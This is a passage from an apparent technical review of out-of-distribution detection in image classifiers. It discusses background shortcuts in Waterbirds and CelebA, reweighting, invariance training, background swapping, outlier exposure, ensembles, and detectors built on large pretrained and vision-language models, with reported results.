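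The penalty has to include the label. Suppose a feature is active for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and inactive for the other two groups. In the reweighted data it is active for half the images on each background, so the feature alone gives no information about the background, but the feature and label together determine it. A penalty on the feature alone would be zero, while the joint penalty would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible value with two equally common backgrounds. In the experiments, penalising the features alone worked worse.

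Reweighting the data also matters because most waterbirds in the original data are on water, so a bird's shape predicts the background. A penalty computed from the original data would push the network to discard information about the bird's shape.

With both changes, detection by Mahalanobis distance generally improved. The exceptions were the coloured digits and, at $r=0.9$, CelebA, where the results varied widely between runs. The failure on the digits may have occurred because the digit matched its label only 75% of the time, so each class contained both zeros and ones. Without colour, the features of a class form two clusters, and the class average that the Mahalanobis distance uses lies between them.

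At $r=0.9$ on Waterbirds, a separate classifier could identify the background from the network's features with an AUROC of 93.5% after standard training and 92.7% after reweighting. The penalty reduced this to 74.5%. Reweighting therefore improved output-based detection while leaving nearly all of the background information in place, which supports the idea that a shortcut affects how the output uses the features more than which features the network has. The gain from the penalty gives some support to the scoring view, because the background made a distance-based score less effective even though that score could, in principle, have ignored it.

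The penalty also had drawbacks. On images of house numbers, which share no background with Waterbirds, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability at $r=0.9$ rose from 91.5% to 96.3% with reweighting but fell to 69.8% when the penalty was added. The Mahalanobis distance reached 100% on the same images, so a user who wants both kinds of score might need two networks. The critic must also be retrained after every step of the classifier, which makes training computationally demanding.

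### Why invariance training did not help

Ming and colleagues had already tried to remove the influence of the background through training, with little success. They used five methods designed for *domain generalisation*, classifying known objects correctly in new surroundings. These methods divide the training images into environments, here water and land, and train a classifier to work in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains features for which the same final layer is best in every environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments. DANN trains the features so that a second network can't predict which environment an image came from, and CDANN does the same within each class. The fifth method was Group DRO.

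The table gives the results of the energy score on spurious OOD inputs, with $r=0.7$ for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

| Training | Waterbirds FPR95 | Waterbirds AUROC | CelebA FPR95 | CelebA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.2% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 82.0% |
| IRM | 72.4% | 81.3% | 70.1% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 68.8% | 83.4% |
| REx | 73.8% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 81.9% |
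| DANN | 72.8% | 81.1% | 70.0% | 82.3% |
| CDANN | 72.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% | 82.9% |

The largest fall in FPR95 on Waterbirds was 3.4 points, while the standard deviation across runs was more than 11 points for every method. This result counts against the wrong-cue view only if the methods made the networks rely less on the background, and there are reasons to doubt that they did.

Ming and colleagues point to their own theory, in which a classifier can satisfy the invariance condition and still use a background cue. Zhang and Ranganath blame the choice of environments. If one environment contains all the water scenes and the other all the land scenes, no background appears in both, so doing well on water doesn't restrict what the network does on land. It can favour "waterbird" in one and "landbird" in the other. The methods need environments in which the same background correlates with the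 label to different degrees. If 90% of the birds on water were waterbirds in one environment and 60% in another, no single weight for water would suit both.

Group DRO runs into a similar problem. If the groups are just water and land, reweighting them doesn't change the share of birds on water that are waterbirds. Ming and colleagues describe groups based on both label and background, but Zhang and Ranganath note that the software library behind these experiments requires every class to be present in each environment, so the groups must have been based on background alone. Even with the right groups, Group DRO might not be ideal for detection. It concentrates on the worst group, so its objective doesn't reward raising the network's confidence on the others, whereas an output-based detector works better when confidence is high on all familiar images.

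DANN fails for a different reason. It makes the features independent of the background in the original, unweighted data, and so tends to remove information about the bird as well.

Reweighting raised AUROC by 4.7 points over standard training, compared with 2.0 points for Group DRO in the earlier experiments. Each study generated its own version of Waterbirds, so this comparison is rough. Still, the failure of invariance training is only weak evidence against the wrong-cue view, because it is unclear whether that training removed the shortcut.

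### Swapping backgrounds

Reweighting can't help when the training data contain no minority images. Every bird on water is then a waterbird and every bird on land is a landbird, so $p_D(y \mid z)=1$ for every training image. The correlation between label and background stays perfect after reweighting, which gives all images the same weight if the classes are equal in size.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create the missing images instead. People first mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds). A network trained on these pictures separates object from background in the rest, and a generative model fills in the background where the object was. The classifier then trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The method picks a class at random and uses the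 background from one of that class's images, so it doesn't need to know the background's type. On Waterbirds, this gives every bird an even chance of a water or land background.

When Roder and Schweighofer removed all minority images from Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and Group DRO reached only 27.6%. Background swapping reached 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for the best alternative, which needs the outline of the object in every training image. Waterbirds suits background swapping unusually well because its creators also made it by pasting birds onto new scenes.

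These figures, which are for known birds, show that swapping can break a shortcut, as can data pruning or a large learning rate. But a network that correctly classifies a duck on grass could still accept a boat as a bird. *BackMix* (2025) is more relevant because it concerns open-set recognition, where a classifier must also reject classes absent from its training data. It combines the foreground of one image with the backgrounds of others and reports that this significantly improves existing methods.

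The wrong-cue view predicts that result, but *BackMix* gives two reasons for it: mixing removes the association between object and background, and backgrounds unrelated to the class act as examples of unfamiliar input. If the improvement comes mainly from those examples, it fits better with the view that a classifier learns what does not belong to its classes only if training requires it to.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

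*Outlier exposure* gives the network such a reason directly. During training, it sees a second collection of images from outside the known classes and learns to be undecided about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, which is 10% with ten classes. Li and colleagues, whose classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks could not detect dogs, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and a separate collection of photographs, TIN-597, as outliers.

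Detection improved on most of the collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. Networks can therefore learn to flag new classes when the loss rewards it. This supports the view that standard training does not reward it, and the failure on digits suggests that what networks learn depends on which outliers they are trained on.

The network also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. The shifted images included new photographs as well as CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur or fog. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. But lower confidence alone would not change which class ranks first, so the training must also have changed the features or the order of the logits. A detector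 improved in this way may flag more new objects but misclassify more familiar ones in fog.

An alternative is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

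This is the clearest case of the failure that the second view predicts. To separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, the network only has to recognize that a porcupine is an animal. Its training doesn't teach it to tell one small animal from another. But two example classes are very few, and a broader selection would presumably cover more of the inputs the network might receive. Dietterich and Guyer's earlier experiment suggests this, since adding 80 classes to the training set made new ones much easier to detect. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work if its examples represent the inputs to be detected, but they consider this unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar object may be different.

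### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Other methods try to separate two reasons for an uncertain answer. The image may be ambiguous, or the training data may have left open which classifier is right. A Bayesian method represents the second kind of uncertainty by using many possible sets of weights $\theta$ instead of one, and an ensemble approximates this with several trained networks. If $H$ is entropy and the average runs over the possible weights, then

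$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

If two networks' predictions average to an even split between "cat" and "truck", the total entropy is 0.69. If both networks are undecided, all of it is in the first term on the right. If each is certain of a different class, all of it is in the last term, which measures disagreement. The hope is that networks agree about familiar images and disagree about new ones.

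Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is about which known class is right. As the training set grows, the data determine the weights more precisely and the disagreement shrinks, even for a picture of a class that is still missing from the training set. To test this, they trained a linear layer on features from a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Gaussian to approximate the range of plausible weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single classifier.

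The argument is stronger for this method than for ensembles. With fixed features, a linear layer has one best solution, and more data bring the plausible weights closer to it. The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and can learn different features however much data they have. The experiment did not test whether more data also reduce their disagreement. Earlier results still suggest that ensembles have limits, since copies of ResNet-50 usually gave the same wrong answer, and an easy shortcut misled every network in Hidayat's ensembles.

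If every network in an ensemble classifies a boat on a lake as "waterbird", averaging their predictions won't reveal that it is a boat. The networks could all make this mistake because they share a shortcut or because none of them learned what distinguishes boats from birds, so a weak result for ensembles does not favour either explanation.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

Training a network on more kinds of image encourages it to learn fine distinctions. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer that learned its features from internet-scale data without labels. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, detection by maximum logit accepted 80.4% of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD as familiar for ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the large transformer. The improvement is considerable, but the two models differ in architecture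 and training method as well as training data.

Li and colleagues' linear oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC even for this transformer. The shortfall shrinks very slowly as models grow, though using a nonlinear rule or features from an earlier layer might reduce it.

However, the oracle still did much better than the best practical detector. As with the smaller networks, selecting the most useful components for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap, although the selection required examples of the unfamiliar images. Much of the avoidable error in the largest models therefore came from the score, as the third view predicts.

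Pretraining can also make detection look better than it is. Across 54 models, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored much higher on ImageNet-OOD than other models of similar accuracy. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on the supposedly new classes. Their higher scores are weak evidence that the models can detect truly new classes, but they show that networks can represent the difference once their training requires it, which again supports the second view.

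More training on the target task can make detection worse, as it generally did when Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds. Training on two classes of birds does little to preserve the distinctions a network learned from a thousand classes.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can detect unfamiliar images without training on the known classes. They map images and text into the same vector space, so a detector can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and flag it if none matches well. Zohrabi and colleagues report that two such detectors, MCM and CMA, separate the birds in Waterbirds from empty landscapes with AUROCs of 98.4% and 98.6%. Ming and colleagues' networks, trained on Waterbirds, reached about 80% with the energy score at $r=0.9$.

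This apparent large advantage for broad pretraining comes from a weak test. As Zohrabi and colleagues point out, the correlation in the Waterbirds training set is irrelevant to a model that never trained on it. A detector also only has to detect that the bird is missing. That doesn't require language, since their own detector reached 99.0% in the same comparison using only images.

CLIP is nearly perfect at detecting that a bird is absent, but far less reliable at distinguishing the two classes of bird. When Roder and Schweighofer used it to classify Waterbirds without further training, its accuracy was 60.0% overall and only 31.5% in the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model that they prompted to ignore the background, reached 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group. Because the task has two classes, CLIP's worst-group accuracy of below 50% suggests systematic errors. The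 cause could be the background or the way CLIP encodes words such as "waterbird".

Results on larger collections are also high. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 95.0% and an average FPR95 of 21.6% with ImageNet as the familiar collection. AUROC ranged from 90.8% on Textures to 99.7% on iNaturalist. However, the unfamiliar images were not chosen for sharing a cue with a known class.

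A more demanding test would use cues that these models could have learned from their own data. Captions that mention hummingbirds may often accompany photographs of bird feeders, so a model trained on captions could associate the two just as an ImageNet classifier does. Unlike an image of an empty lake, an image of an empty feeder, or of a bee on one, would test for that shortcut if "hummingbird" were among the known classes.
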